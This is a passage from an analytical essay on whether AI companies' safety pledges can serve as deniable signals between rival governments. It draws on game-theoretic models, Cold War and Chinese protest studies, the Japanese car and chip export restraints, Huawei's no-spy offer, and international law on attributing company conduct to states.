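An AI company fits this role poorly. Both models assume a mediator whom the parties trust, but a company wants revenue and lighter regulation, and nobody appointed it to manage the flow of information between two states. If it announces whatever its government tells it to, it only passes the message on. It can add something only because it has its own reasons for making announcements, and those reasons may distort the message as well as make it less clear.

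*Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) models information reaching a final receiver through a chain of people who all want to influence the decision, as it might pass from a leader through a ministry to a company. When everyone in the chain follows a predictable rule (a pure strategy), intermediaries cannot improve the transmission of information, their order makes no difference, and bias in any of them can only reduce what gets through. *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) shows that any predictable outcome available with a more biased intermediary is also available with a less biased one whose bias runs the same way.

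These conclusions fail if intermediaries randomise, as Ambrus and colleagues report. Alonso (2022) notes that randomised outcomes can be better than those of direct communication, and identifies noise as a driving force behind such gains in several kinds of mediated talk. A company whose decisions look random from abroad, because outsiders cannot see its finances or its board's arguments, does not necessarily randomise in the way the model requires. Ambrus and colleagues also give conditions under which randomising makes no difference. The theory of intermediaries therefore does not show that companies have a general advantage over diplomats. The better argument for using companies is that they sometimes make pledges for their own reasons.

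### One pledge, two thresholds

The earlier example, in which a rival starts with an estimate of 0.30 that the other government prefers restraint, can show how much cover those reasons provide. As before, the numbers are only an illustration. A restraint-preferring government now always encourages a pledge, and its company always agrees. A race-preferring government never encourages one. Whatever the government wants, companies pledge unprompted with probability *q*. After a pledge, Bayes' rule gives

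P(restraint-preferring, given the pledge) = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

The rival takes a small reciprocal step, such as agreeing to exchange test results, if it puts the probability that the government prefers restraint above 0.5. Domestic critics accuse the government of being behind the pledge, but they can convince others only if the probability that it was is above 0.8. In this example, only a government that prefers restraint encourages pledges, so the two probabilities are the same.

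| Probability that companies pledge unprompted (*q*) | Estimate after a pledge | Does the rival respond? | Does the accusation stick? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.68 | Yes | No |
| 0.30 | 0.59 | Yes | No |
| 0.60 | 0.42 | No | No |

The signal is both useful and deniable if *q* lies between about 0.11 and 0.43. Below that range, companies pledge unprompted so rarely that everybody can tell the government is behind a pledge. Above it, unprompted pledges are too common for the rival to act on one. Within it, the rival and the critics hold exactly the same belief, which is strong enough for the rival to act on but not for the critics. This answers the simple form of the objection that deniability destroys the information.

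The range doesn't depend on encouragement always succeeding. If encouragement works four times in five and *q* is 0.3, a pledge raises the estimate to 0.55, which is still enough. A missing pledge would lower the estimate only to 0.08, whereas in the original example it proves that the government prefers to race.

A deniable pledge works only if critics need more confidence than the rival does. If critics also needed only 0.5, no value of *q* would work and the objection would be right. A rival willing to act at one third, like the one considering talks in the earlier example, would tolerate a *q* as high as 0.86. A rival needs more confidence to make large concessions, so a deniable pledge is better suited to starting an exchange of small steps than to supporting a treaty. In a country where a rumour is enough to ruin an official, the critics' threshold may be very low.

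A pledge can persuade the rival without persuading critics at home if the two audiences have different information, even if their thresholds are the same. Suppose both need an estimate of 0.7 and *q* is 0.3, so that the pledge leaves both at 0.59. If the rival also has an intelligence report that is twice as likely to exist when the government wants limits, its estimate rises to 0.74, while the critics' stays at 0.59. The critics could easily be the better-informed audience instead, because they may have sources in the ministry or the power to summon executives to a hearing. If an executive testifies that an official asked for the pledge, the government can no longer plausibly deny its role.

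The two audiences may also disagree about *q*. Domestic critics who know the company well might put it at 0.5, so their estimate after a pledge would be 0.46. A foreign official who thinks companies in that country rarely act alone might put it at 0.15, so the official's estimate would be 0.74. The rival then responds, rightly or wrongly, and the government stays safe from its domestic critics.

Repeated pledges reduce deniability. If *q* is 0.3 and a second company makes a pledge for independent reasons, the estimate rises from 0.59 to 0.83, and the accusation becomes hard to deny. The survey researcher benefits from repeated questions because she wants to know about the whole ministry, but a government that encourages pledge after pledge is like a single official who has to toss the coin and answer again every week. Uncertainty about *q* weakens the effect. If *q* is equally likely to be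 0.1 or 0.5, the second pledge raises the estimate only to 0.77, since two pledges may just mean that companies in that country pledge readily.

### When a race-preferring government imitates

So far, race-preferring governments in the model have not tried to look restrained. If such a government encourages pledges half the time and *q* is 0.3, a pledge appears under it with probability 0.65. After seeing a pledge, the rival then puts the probability that the government prefers restraint at only 0.40, so it does nothing and the signal fails. At this value of *q*, the signal works only if race-preferring governments encourage pledges less than about 18 per cent of the time.

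Imitation also means that officials can be behind the pledge without wanting limits, which was not true before. In this case the probability that they were behind it is 0.86. Critics can now convincingly accuse them of being behind it, but the rival still has too little reason to respond.

If a race-preferring government gains more from the rival's response than it loses from the company's restraint, it would always imitate if the rival were sure to respond. The rival would then stop responding. The two can instead settle into a pattern where the government imitates just often enough to hold the estimate at 0.5 and the rival responds only some of the time. The pledge still moves the estimate then, but on average the rival gains nothing by acting on it.

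Imitation must therefore be costly, and a token cost is unlikely to be enough. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) studied senders who send both free messages and messages in which misreporting is costly. As that cost shrinks toward zero, the model approaches pure cheap talk.

Deniability makes this harder because it weakens blame from hawks at home, which in the two-audience example restrained the government that preferred to race. But a company that stops training larger models for six months still falls behind by the same amount, whoever asked it to stop.

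## Archives and experiments: how observers read unofficial and private signals

In the models, a rival notices a pledge, considers who might be behind it and correctly updates its estimate of the government's intentions. Real officials are busy and suspicious, and may do none of this. The available evidence on how people read unofficial messages concerns threats, protests, bribes and secret wars rather than company pledges, so it applies to pledges only by analogy.

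### Words and actions in the Berlin crisis

Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, studied what changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve (Moscow's willingness to use force over Berlin) between 1958 and 1963. In those years, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev issued two ultimatums over the Western presence in West Berlin, and East Germany built the Wall.

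Katagiri and Min collected more than 18,000 documents. The State Department's classified files, mostly cables from American missions, supplied 3,977 records of what Soviet officials said in private. An American monitoring service supplied 10,715 translations of public statements, and 3,726 White House documents recorded how American leaders interpreted these signals. To track actions, they searched New York Times reports and found 91 hostile military events. In 81 of them, soldiers detained or halted military convoys and transports.

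The coders read about 1,900 passages of up to 300 words and marked whether each one expressed a Soviet willingness to use force or recorded a perception of it. A statistical model learned from these passages which words were associated with each label, then classified the rest. Katagiri and Min could then test, week by week, which kinds of signal were associated with more alarm in the White House.

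| One additional signal | Long-run rise in White House documents perceiving Soviet resolve |
|---|---|
| A hostile military event | 12 to 15% |
| A private threat from a senior official | 5 to 8% |
| A public threat from a senior official | 2 to 3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

The percentages are relative to a weekly average of about 2.5 documents, so even a private threat from a senior official added only about a fifth of a document at most. The percentages come from Katagiri and Min's April 2018 draft, and the published article reports the same ranking. The difference between private and public statements is less certain than the table suggests, because within the draft's margins of error, a senior official's public threat could have had as large an effect as a private one.

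They attribute the ranking to noise rather than cost. A government's public statements address several audiences, so they are less consistent with one another than its private ones, and this was true of the Soviet statements. Attention was also scarce, since only 13 of the 172 National Security Council meetings between 1958 and Kennedy's death explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin.

The study's findings are discouraging for company pledges, which are public words written for customers, regulators and recruits as well as foreigners. Actions did best in the study, but they were things like halted convoys, which the White House could hardly overlook. A government's permission for a pledge might also count as an action, but it may consist only of officials not objecting, which is easier to miss.

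Some of the private messages were second-hand, which makes them slightly more like proxy signals. In September 1962, the American embassy in Moscow reported that the German ambassador, after a long talk with Khrushchev, was convinced that the Soviets would sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany soon after the American elections. Katagiri and Min counted this as a private Soviet signal, but their regressions do not show whether the White House gave second-hand reports less weight than direct messages.

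They also recount how a major public signal failed in 1973. During that year's Middle East war, the Nixon administration put American forces on a higher nuclear alert to show Moscow its resolve. Many Soviet leaders concluded instead that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. A rival interpreting a company's pledge nearly always has a domestic explanation available too.

The Berlin results are correlations in time. If private threats and memoranda expressing worry increased in the same week, the threats may have caused the worry, or some third event may have caused both. The study also measured fear rather than reassurance, and the White House might have reacted much less to private hints of moderation than to private threats.

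Katagiri and Min suggest, but did not test, that if private statements tend to follow public ones, leaders may be using the private channel to point out which public messages they meant for the adversary. A diplomat could similarly tell a counterpart that the government had approved last week's company pledge. The rival would learn something that critics at home would not, but it would have to take the diplomat's word for it.

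*How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2021) reports a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a hypothetical case at random to measure how much each one affects people's judgments. It describes ordinary citizens as "intuitive deterrence theorists" who judge resolve by a country's capabilities, stakes, past behaviour and costly signals. This suggests that observers would weigh a pledge against what they already believe about the other country's chips, laboratories and record.

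However, citizens do not run foreign policy, and resolve is not the same as willingness to accept limits. An observer looking for resolve might interpret a pledge of restraint as weakness. A president and an intelligence analyst could also disagree about the same pledge. Yarhi-Milo's "selective attention thesis", which she tested on American assessments of Soviet intentions, holds that political leaders and intelligence services pick out different signals and interpret them differently.

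### Permission as a signal: protest in China

The closest existing account of permission as a signal is the argument about popular movements mentioned earlier, from Weiss (2013), *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*. Weiss argues that foreigners can learn something from whether a government allows or represses an anti-foreign protest, because the protest may turn against the government but repressing it is also risky and damaging. Allowing the protest shows resolve, since the crowd makes it harder for the government to give way, while preventing it shows that the government will anger its own nationalists to keep room for a compromise.

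The theory is interesting because China has allowed some anti-foreign protests and stopped others. The authorities permitted anti-American demonstrations in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but repressed them in 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations adds, in a notice for Weiss's later book (NCUSCR, 2014), that China tolerated anti-Japanese protests in 1985, 2005 and 2012 but banned them in 1990 and 1996.

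If American officials read these decisions as the theory predicts, they took the 1999 protests as a sign that Beijing would be hard to move, and the absence of protests in 2001 as a sign that it wanted to settle. Weiss drew on Chinese government deliberations, press reports, memoirs and her own interviews. According to American University's *Summary of “Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China”*, she concluded that the decision to allow or suppress protest significantly affected how foreign observers interpreted both crises. This is good evidence that foreigners pay attention to what a government permits, but weaker evidence of how much they learn from it, because the embassy bombing and the mid-air collision differed in many ways besides whether protests followed.

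According to the notice for Weiss's book, China has never allowed protests over Taiwan, the issue its nationalists care about most. An observer who took the absence of protests for a lack of resolve would have been badly wrong. Similarly, a government might forbid its companies to promise anything about military AI to reserve the subject for its own negotiators, not because it would refuse limits.

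How well does the protest model fit company pledges?

| | Nationalist protest | Company pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Danger in allowing it | The crowd may turn on the government | Some lost speed, or almost none if the pledge is weak |
| Cost of stopping it | Arrests, and anger among nationalists | Perhaps only a private telephone call |
| Visibility of the decision | High, because crowds or police are in the streets | Low, unless an official speaks or signs |
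| Cost of changing course later | High once people have gathered | Usually low |

The comparison with protests does not fit pledges very well. Allowing a protest is a credible signal because both allowing and stopping it are dangerous, while a government can often allow or stop a pledge without much trouble. In an invented example, a resolute government allows a protest with probability 0.7 and an irresolute one with probability 0.2. An observer who initially puts the probability that the government is resolute at 0.30 raises it to 0.60 after seeing a protest. The pledge in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, raised the estimate that the government preferred restraint only to 0.41.

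The analogy is closer if someone powerful at home demands that the government overturn the pledge. Suppose a company pauses the training of larger models, and legislators call on the president to cancel its contracts. A president who publicly refuses accepts a political loss that a president who preferred to race would have little reason to accept. This resembles the Chinese government's decision in 2001 to frustrate its own nationalists. The government also loses most of its deniability, because everyone has seen it defend the pledge.

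The wider idea that foreigners learn from domestic decisions has some support. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* argues that leaders can gain a reputation abroad for resolve through their choices at home, a possibility that earlier research had almost entirely overlooked. This argument is again about resolve. A leader who faces down domestic critics of a pledge might look both firm and moderate, and a rival would have to decide which mattered more.

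### Hints that everybody understands

A motorist who wants to bribe his way out of a ticket does not know whether the policeman is corrupt. In *The logic of indirect speech*, Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008) developed a theory of why people in such situations hint. A corrupt officer can accept a veiled offer, while an honest one will hesitate to make an arrest over it. The hint works only if the honest officer needs to be surer of its meaning before acting than the corrupt officer does. Likewise, a deniable pledge works only if domestic critics need to be surer of its meaning before acting than the rival government does.

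In one experiment in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker (2010) asked 23 participants to distribute points among four wordings of a bribe, from very vague to overt, given different ticket prices and shares of honest officers. Participants preferred vaguer wordings when more officers were honest. They also judged that, for each of the three veiled wordings, a corrupt officer was more likely to take the money than an honest one was to make an arrest.

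Hinting is harder to explain when the meaning is obvious. In another experiment, 31 Harvard undergraduates read stories about a bribe offered to an officer, a threat and a sexual proposition, each with four possible wordings. All but one said the officer would be 100 per cent certain of what an overt offer of a bribe meant. For a thinly veiled offer, the most common answer was 99 per cent.

Lee and Pinker think the missing percentage point matters. As long as nobody has stated the proposal outright, both people can go on as if it had never happened. Direct words also create common knowledge, in which each person knows that the other knows, and so on. After a hint, each may understand fully but still be unsure how much the other has understood.

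Two governments could similarly both be almost certain that a company's pledge was an overture, yet prefer that nobody called it one. If the rival ignores the pledge, it has not rejected an offer, and the first government has not suffered a public refusal. Deniability may therefore require giving up less information than the earlier calculations implied. In those calculations, a government could no longer credibly deny the overture once critics could put its probability above 0.8. But a government can remain safe even at 0.99 if critics need an admission or a document, though not if they are willing to act on a strong suspicion.

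One of Lee and Pinker's results complicates this argument. They had predicted that a veiled proposition would become less clear as people passed it on, but their participants thought a friend who heard about the proposition later would be more certain of its meaning than the woman who had received it. The other two stories produced similar trends. If something like this happens with pledges, legislators who read about one in a newspaper could be more convinced of the government's role than the foreign ministry it was meant for. That would work against a government trying to reach its rival without alerting its critics.

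Neither result deserves much weight, since the participants were guessing what fictional characters would think. The hints were also clearer than a pledge is likely to be. Lee and Pinker chose the wordings after a pilot study with 30 students, and every story had one identifiable speaker. A rival looking at a company's pledge first has to work out whether anybody was hinting.

### Secret operations and implausible deniability

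Governments also send messages through operations they do not admit to. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* (2017) that leaders have used covert action to convey their intentions, and cite Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia. Most earlier research treated secrecy as an alternative to signalling, because a secret act lacks the publicity that makes a commitment credible. Hanni, in *Intelligence and strategic communication*, calls *Covert Communication* a pioneering study and notes that it draws on Cold War cases in which the audience was an ally or a rival.

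People under a bombing raid know it is happening, whatever the American public has been told. So a message can reach its target without being public, which helps the case for deniable signals. But bombing is expensive and dangerous, and letting a company make a safety pledge usually isn't. Historical cases can also show that such communication happens without showing how often it goes wrong.

The intelligence historians Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argue in *Grey is the new black* (2018) that plausible deniability was already doubtful in its supposed heyday, and that leaders now embrace **implausible deniability**. By this they mean that a government refuses to acknowledge an operation even though everybody can guess who is behind it, and uses the resulting ambiguity.

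A government that convenes a meeting of AI companies and then describes the resulting pledge as the industry's own idea is doing something similar but much milder. Even if nobody believes the denial, the rival has no official promise to quote back at the government and does not have to give a formal answer. The denial protects the government much less at home, where critics can act on a guess that it was behind the pledge. Cormac and Aldrich write about how sponsors behave and do not measure how much their rivals learn.

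Deniability may also depend on having another believable explanation. Joseph and Malis (2026), in *Cover Stories*, describe how President Eisenhower chose to attract attention while carrying out a controversial policy that he wanted to keep secret. This does not fit the standard view that governments keep deniability by leaving no direct evidence and avoiding attention. They argue that governments consider more than the risk of direct exposure. A company's commercial motives usually explain its pledge, but if the company had no believable reason of its own, an official who asked for the pledge can have trouble denying it even without a written record.

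### The missing experiment

No published experiment, wargame or survey appears to have measured what observers conclude about a government when an AI company from its country makes a pledge, though such a study would not be difficult to design.

Participants would read about a fictional country with advanced AI companies and estimate the probability that its government would accept mutual limits. They would then read a news report and estimate the probability again. One group's report would contain no pledge. In the other five groups' reports, a company would make the same pledge while its government tolerated, encouraged, convened, co-signed or compelled it. Half of each of these five groups could read about an undemanding promise, such as publishing test results, and half about a demanding one, such as training no larger models for a year.

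The researchers should also ask how likely the pledge would have been under a restraint-preferring government and under a race-preferring one. The answers would supply values for *a* and *b* in the formal model, which so far has used only invented ones. The researchers could then check whether people update according to Bayes' rule or rely on a general impression of the country.

Additional participants would play legislators in the company's home state. They would say how sure they needed to be that the government was involved before accusing it of holding the country back, and participants playing the rival would say how sure they needed to be before making a small concession. If the legislators did not need to be surer than the rival, the main argument for deniable pledges would be seriously weakened.

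If participants' estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the average estimate from 30 to 41 per cent. Detecting a rise of only five points would take about 390 people per group. Researchers could recruit that many members of the public, but hardly that many serving officials, whose judgments matter most.

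Participants in a survey notice the pledge because the researcher has put it in front of them. A wargame with former diplomats and intelligence analysts could partly make up for this, because researchers could bury the pledge among dozens of other reports and see whether anybody noticed it. It would have too few players for precise estimates, however. Both designs would need Chinese and American participants, since the two groups may disagree about how much control each government has over its companies.

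## Earlier cases: companies that gave undertakings in place of their governments

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the best substitute is the record of companies that promised foreigners something their governments would not or could not promise. Japanese carmakers limited their exports to the United States from 1981, and after 1986 Japanese chipmakers came under pressure to stop selling below cost abroad. In 2019 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, offered to sign "no-spy" agreements with foreign governments. In each case, people abroad had to judge how much of the promise came from the company and how much from the state.

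### Japanese cars

On 1 May 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that Japanese companies would send no more than 1.68 million cars to the United States in the year that began in April, 7.7 per cent fewer than the year before. American carmakers had lost more than $4 billion in 1980, and senators had introduced a bill to cap imports of Japanese cars at 1.6 million.

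Both governments called the limit voluntary, but the carmakers rejected MITI's plan in late April, according to McElroy, Creamer and Workman (1985) in *A Review of Recent Developments in the U.S. Automobile Industry*, a study for the US International Trade Commission. MITI went ahead anyway. It gave each company a quota based on its exports in 1979 and 1980 and checked the figures every month, according to Toyota's company history, *U.S. Sales Structure Strengthened amid Voluntary Restraints*.

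MITI relied on "administrative guidance", the Japanese practice in which officials tell companies what they want without issuing a legal order. Sousa (1982) notes in *Regulating Japanese Automobile Imports* that officials could reward or punish companies through loans, licences and tax concessions, and that MITI had said it would impose compulsory controls if shipments reached the quotas. This pressure was close to compulsion on the scale of state involvement introduced at the start.

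The American government had more need than the Japanese to call the export restraints "voluntary". President Reagan had promised carworkers relief from imports but also advocated free trade. *The Route to Japan's Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*, by Cohen, draws on interviews with the American officials involved and describes legal obstacles too. The Trade Commission had voted three to two that imports were not the main cause of the industry's troubles, so the president probably lacked the authority to enforce a formal agreement. A quota imposed by the United States alone would have broken the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed world trade.

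The Japanese government feared that a quota passed by Congress could become permanent and spread to other goods, whereas MITI could adjust limits it set itself. Cohen adds that observers widely assumed MITI officials were delighted at the prospect of controlling an industry that had often ignored their guidance. An American who saw the limits only as a sign of goodwill would have missed that motive.

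The companies also risked antitrust lawsuits in the United States if they agreed among themselves to restrict supply, but they had a defence if their government had forced them to. In April, a senior MITI official went to Washington to ask the Justice Department how Japan could run the limits safely. Sousa concluded that guidance alone would not protect the companies and that MITI had to back it with its statutory powers. The carmakers therefore needed proof of state compulsion, which a government seeking deniability would want to avoid giving. In Britain, by contrast, Japanese and British carmakers had agreed between themselves to limit Japanese cars to 11 per cent of the market.

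The talks also left a rare record of how well governments understand each other's hints. Reagan had the American ambassador in Tokyo informally tell Japan's foreign minister, Masayoshi Ito, that a voluntary cutback might prevent a quota law. Ito heard much the same from Reagan and two other senior officials in Washington, and said afterwards that he had found no specific policy direction there. By April, in Cohen's account, the Japanese understood what the administration wanted in principle, but not how many cars it had in mind.

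They found out only when William Brock, the US Trade Representative, flew to Tokyo. Brock had instructions not to suggest any numbers. When MITI's minister proposed 1.7 million cars for one year, Brock telephoned senators and then said he feared this would not stop Congress from passing a quota law. The next day the minister offered a stricter package, and Brock said the threat of such a law was over. Deniable hints had conveyed the direction of the request, as a vague message does in Crawford and Sobel's model, but settling the amount required face-to-face talks with an official.

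An even more deniable message may have failed. Cohen reports one Japanese observer's claim that car industry leaders had hinted in 1980 that they might accept a restraint they designed themselves. The Americans did not respond, and Cohen thinks they probably never noticed.

Japan kept to the limits. American statistics show that imports from Japan fell from 1.99 million cars in 1980 to 1.80 million in 1982, when MITI's total allowance was 1.83 million, including separate limits for jeep-type vehicles and for Puerto Rico. Imports in 1983 were slightly higher, at 1.87 million, but the American figures covered calendar years and the limits ran from April to March. MITI raised the main ceiling to 1.85 million in 1984, and Japan kept a ceiling until March 1994, even though two American administrations had made clear that they no longer wanted one.

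MITI had limited the number of cars but not their value, so the companies shipped more expensive models and raised prices. McElroy and colleagues estimated that the restraint added $185 to the average price of a Japanese car in the United States in 1981 and $1,300 in 1984. An economist cited by Cohen estimated that Japanese carmakers made up to $3 billion in extra profit in 1984. By then the limits were not a costly signal, because they were increasing the income of Japan's champion firms rather than sacrificing it.

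### Japanese semiconductors

The dispute over Japanese chips led to a formal ruling on whether a government can deny responsibility for its companies' restraint. In September 1986, Japan and the United States agreed to a five-year arrangement. The United States suspended its cases against Japanese companies for dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices, and Japan promised to monitor the companies' costs and export prices, including on sales to countries other than the United States.

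MITI discouraged cheap exports without forbidding them. It called producers and exporters to meetings, asked them to avoid dumping, pointed out the likely consequences of ignoring the request, and asked again if they did not comply. The European Economic Community complained that this raised prices for its own chip buyers. Singapore claimed that the price of some memory chips had risen from $1.80 to $2.70, according to GATT's *Japan* (1988), the report of the panel that heard the case.

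Japan's defence was a claim of deniability in legal form. It argued that its requests bound nobody, that companies had limited their exports in their own interest, and that GATT's ban on export restrictions did not cover private decisions. The panel replied that the ban applied to government "measures", whatever their legal status. But it accepted that some requests were too weak to count, since governments' involvement with industry ranged from direct orders to occasional consultations. It set two conditions for treating a non-binding request as a government restriction:

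- There had to be reasonable grounds to believe that companies had sufficient incentives to comply, or sufficient disincentives to refuse.
- The restraint had to depend essentially on government action.

If a request met both conditions, the panel considered it different from a mandatory rule only in form.

On incentives, the panel reasoned that by April 1987 the companies knew their government had given Washington an undertaking and that breaking it would hurt Japan. They also knew that MITI could identify anyone selling below cost. Exporters who failed to report their prices, or lied about them, faced up to six months' penal servitude or a fine of up to 200,000 yen.

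These incentives had not been enough by themselves. Between September 1986 and January 1987, when the pressure was weaker, some companies had carried on as before, producing and selling chips to meet what MITI later called "false demand". MITI then tightened its monitoring, revised its demand forecasts and lowered the threshold for requiring export licences from 1 million yen per shipment to 50,000 yen. To assess the second condition, the panel treated the months before these changes as a guide to what companies would have done if left alone. In the earlier example about deniability, that is evidence about *q*, the probability that companies would have acted without encouragement.

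Japan's statements also undermined its case. In April 1987 it had told Washington that it had used administrative guidance to get production cut. In a dispute over farm imports, it had argued that a measure did not have to be mandatory to count as governmental, since it helped Japan there to show that the state had restricted domestic supply. Now it told the panel that the companies had acted for themselves. Farrell and Gibbons's model treats private and public messages separately, but a private message can become public, and a government that claims credit from one audience may then be unable to deny its role to another.

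GATT's council adopted the report on 4 May 1988 (Raghavan 1988, *Semi-Conductor Panel Report Adopted, But*). Japan then had to reconcile conflicting American and European demands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*. The following March, Japan said it would collect export prices only after the chips had left the country (Raghavan 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*). The United States, the original audience for Japan's promises, was not satisfied with all of them either. The arrangement had also committed Japan to encouraging purchases of foreign chips, but American sales there had not grown as expected, so the United States kept sanctions on some Japanese goods.

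The panel's test identifies who caused a restraint, which is only part of what a rival wants to know. Japan met both conditions, but it had acted under heavy American pressure, so its responsibility for the restraint revealed little about what it would have chosen freely. In a later dispute over photographic film, a panel of the World Trade Organization, which had replaced GATT as the forum for such cases in 1995, agreed with the United States that this was not the only possible test.

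### Huawei's offer

In May 2019, Huawei's chairman, Liang Hua, said in London that the company was willing to sign no-spy agreements with governments, including Britain's, and to commit to making equipment without back doors. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had spoken of a similar agreement with Germany the month before. At the time, several countries were deciding whether to let Huawei supply their 5G mobile networks.

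The term "no-spy agreement" came from relations between states. Germany sought one with the United States after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, but failed to get it. Huawei could promise that it would not choose to spy, but foreign governments mainly feared that Beijing would order it to, not least because Chinese law obliges organisations to assist intelligence work. No contract between Huawei and Britain could prevent such an order or stop Chinese intelligence officers from exploiting a flaw that Huawei had left by accident.

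Huawei made the offer because it stood to lose the sales. One likely reason it did not ask Beijing to give the guarantee instead is that its whole defence rested on its independence from the state. Foreigners most needed a guarantee from Beijing, but giving one would have implied that Beijing could control the company's behaviour, as they already suspected.

The offer also gave them little evidence of Huawei's intentions, because Huawei would have gained from making it whether it intended to refuse Chinese intelligence or was already working for it. Because of the double effect of state control described earlier, Huawei could have kept even a sincere promise only as long as Beijing allowed it to.

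No government appears to have changed its policy because of the offer. The day after Liang spoke, President Trump signed an order that allowed his administration to block telecoms equipment from foreign adversaries, and the Commerce Department announced export restrictions on Huawei. Officials had been preparing both steps for some time, so neither was a reply to Liang.

Britain had a better source of information than a promise from Huawei, because a centre overseen by British security officials had inspected the company's products since 2010. In March 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious engineering defects and said it could give only limited assurance about long-term risks. In January 2020 the government decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and cap its share of the rest at 35 per cent. In July it banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment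 from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove what they had already installed by the end of 2027. The main reason it gave was the effect of new American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply.

Germany came closest to relying on a company's promise. A 2021 law required suppliers of critical telecoms components to declare that they were trustworthy. But the law also let the interior ministry consider whether a foreign government controlled the supplier, and Germany based its decision about Huawei on the state behind the company, despite requiring the declaration. In 2024, operators agreed to remove critical Huawei components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026.

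### What the law lets a government deny

A state can bind itself by a public statement, even if nobody promises anything in return. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France's president and ministers then said publicly that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. The International Court of Justice ruled that year that these statements obliged France to stop.

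However, whether such a declaration binds a state also depends on the speaker's office. Under guiding principles adopted in 2006 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind a state by virtue of their functions. Other representatives can do so only in areas where they have authority. The declaration must be public, clear and specific, and must show an intention to be bound. In case of doubt, lawyers should interpret it narrowly.

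A chief executive therefore cannot bind a government, however close the two are. Even a qualified official creates an obligation only by using words that the government would find hard to deny. A foreign minister might bind the state by telling the United Nations that no laboratory in her country would train a model above a certain size, but not by merely welcoming the laboratories' own decision to stay within that limit.

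Another set of rules determines when a state is responsible for what private parties do. The Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility cover three situations that might apply to AI companies:

- Under Article 5, the law has empowered the company to exercise governmental authority, and it acts in that capacity. A private body that issues official licences would be an example.
- Under Article 8, the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The state's ownership of the company is not enough by itself.
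- Under Article 11, the state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. Approval or praise falls short of this.

The rules for attributing a company's conduct to its government concern breaches of international law. If a company abandons a safety pledge, its government usually hasn't breached anything, because it had no obligation to anyone to exercise that restraint. Attribution would matter more if the government had made a binding promise of its own and then told a company to break it.

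Trade law is stricter about encouragement than the rules on state responsibility, under which having only encouraged a company's conduct is an almost complete defence. Since 1995, Article 11 of the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards has barred governments from seeking or maintaining voluntary export restraints. Article 11.3 also bars them from encouraging or supporting equivalent measures by public or private enterprises, so a government that says it only encouraged such a restraint is admitting a breach.

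The table applies these rules to the five degrees of state involvement. It is simplified, because the outcome of a real case would depend on the wording and the evidence.

| Degree | Does it bind the state to the promise? | Is the state responsible for the company's conduct? | Does Article 11.3 forbid it for a trade restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerates | No | No | Probably not |
| Encourages | No | No | Yes |
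| Convenes | No | Only if it also directs the conduct | Yes, if it supports the restraint |
| Co-signs | Only if a qualified official clearly commits the state | Only if it adopts the conduct as its own | Yes |
| Compels | Not without a declaration of its own | Usually, if it gave specific instructions | Yes, and Article 11.1 forbids it directly |

Article 11.3 of the Safeguards Agreement does not cover most AI pledges, because the agreement deals with trade in goods and a promise to test or delay a model is not equivalent to a limit on exports. Even where the article applies, someone has to complain and find evidence that a government encouraged the restraint. The two governments behind a restraint have little reason to complain. In the chip case, the complaint came from third parties who were paying higher prices.

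### Cars could be counted

American customs officers could count Japanese cars as they arrived, so Washington did not have to trust the carmakers or understand MITI's motives. Few AI pledges can be checked this directly by another government.

| Promise | What a foreign government can check for itself |
|---|---|
| To export no more than 1.68 million cars | The number of cars reaching its ports |
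| To sell no chips below cost | The price, but not the maker's cost |
| To build no back doors | The equipment it inspects, but not later secret orders |
| To publish safety tests of AI models | Whether results appear, but not whether the company left any out |
| To train no larger AI model for a year | Perhaps purchases of chips and electricity, but not what runs inside a data centre |

The success of the car limits is weak evidence that AI pledges would work between rivals. If a rival can count the goods a pledge covers, the pledge is useful even when the other government's intentions are unclear. A promise not to train a larger model is harder to check, so the rival has to rely more on its estimate of what the other government wants, and deniability makes that estimate less certain.

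Even a limit that outsiders can check may restrain less than they expect. Japanese carmakers kept to the agreed number of cars but earned more from each one. An AI company that promised to cap the size of its models could similarly spend more on better data or on running its models longer on each problem. It would keep its promise, but its country's AI development would slow much less than the pledge implied.

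The chip panel's method is more useful for AI than its verdict. An analyst for a rival government can ask what a company would lose by refusing its own government's request, and how it behaved before officials became involved. The analyst could roughly estimate *q* from the share of comparable companies that had made the same pledge unprompted. Comparable companies may be hard to find, and those in the same country may have made the pledge because they anticipated what officials wanted.

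Antitrust law could expose a government's role too. If competing AI companies agree to slow down, their lawyers may want an official order or an exemption, as the Japanese carmakers' lawyers did. Such a document would protect the companies, but foreigners would learn far more about the government's involvement from it than from the pledge.

Japan was also an ally that depended on the American market, and Congress could have imposed a quota if the limits had failed. A government facing a rival's AI companies has less leverage. It may be able to withhold chips or market access, but it can't count on the rival government wanting to satisfy it as much as Japan wanted to satisfy the United States.

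## Semi-official talks compared with company pledges

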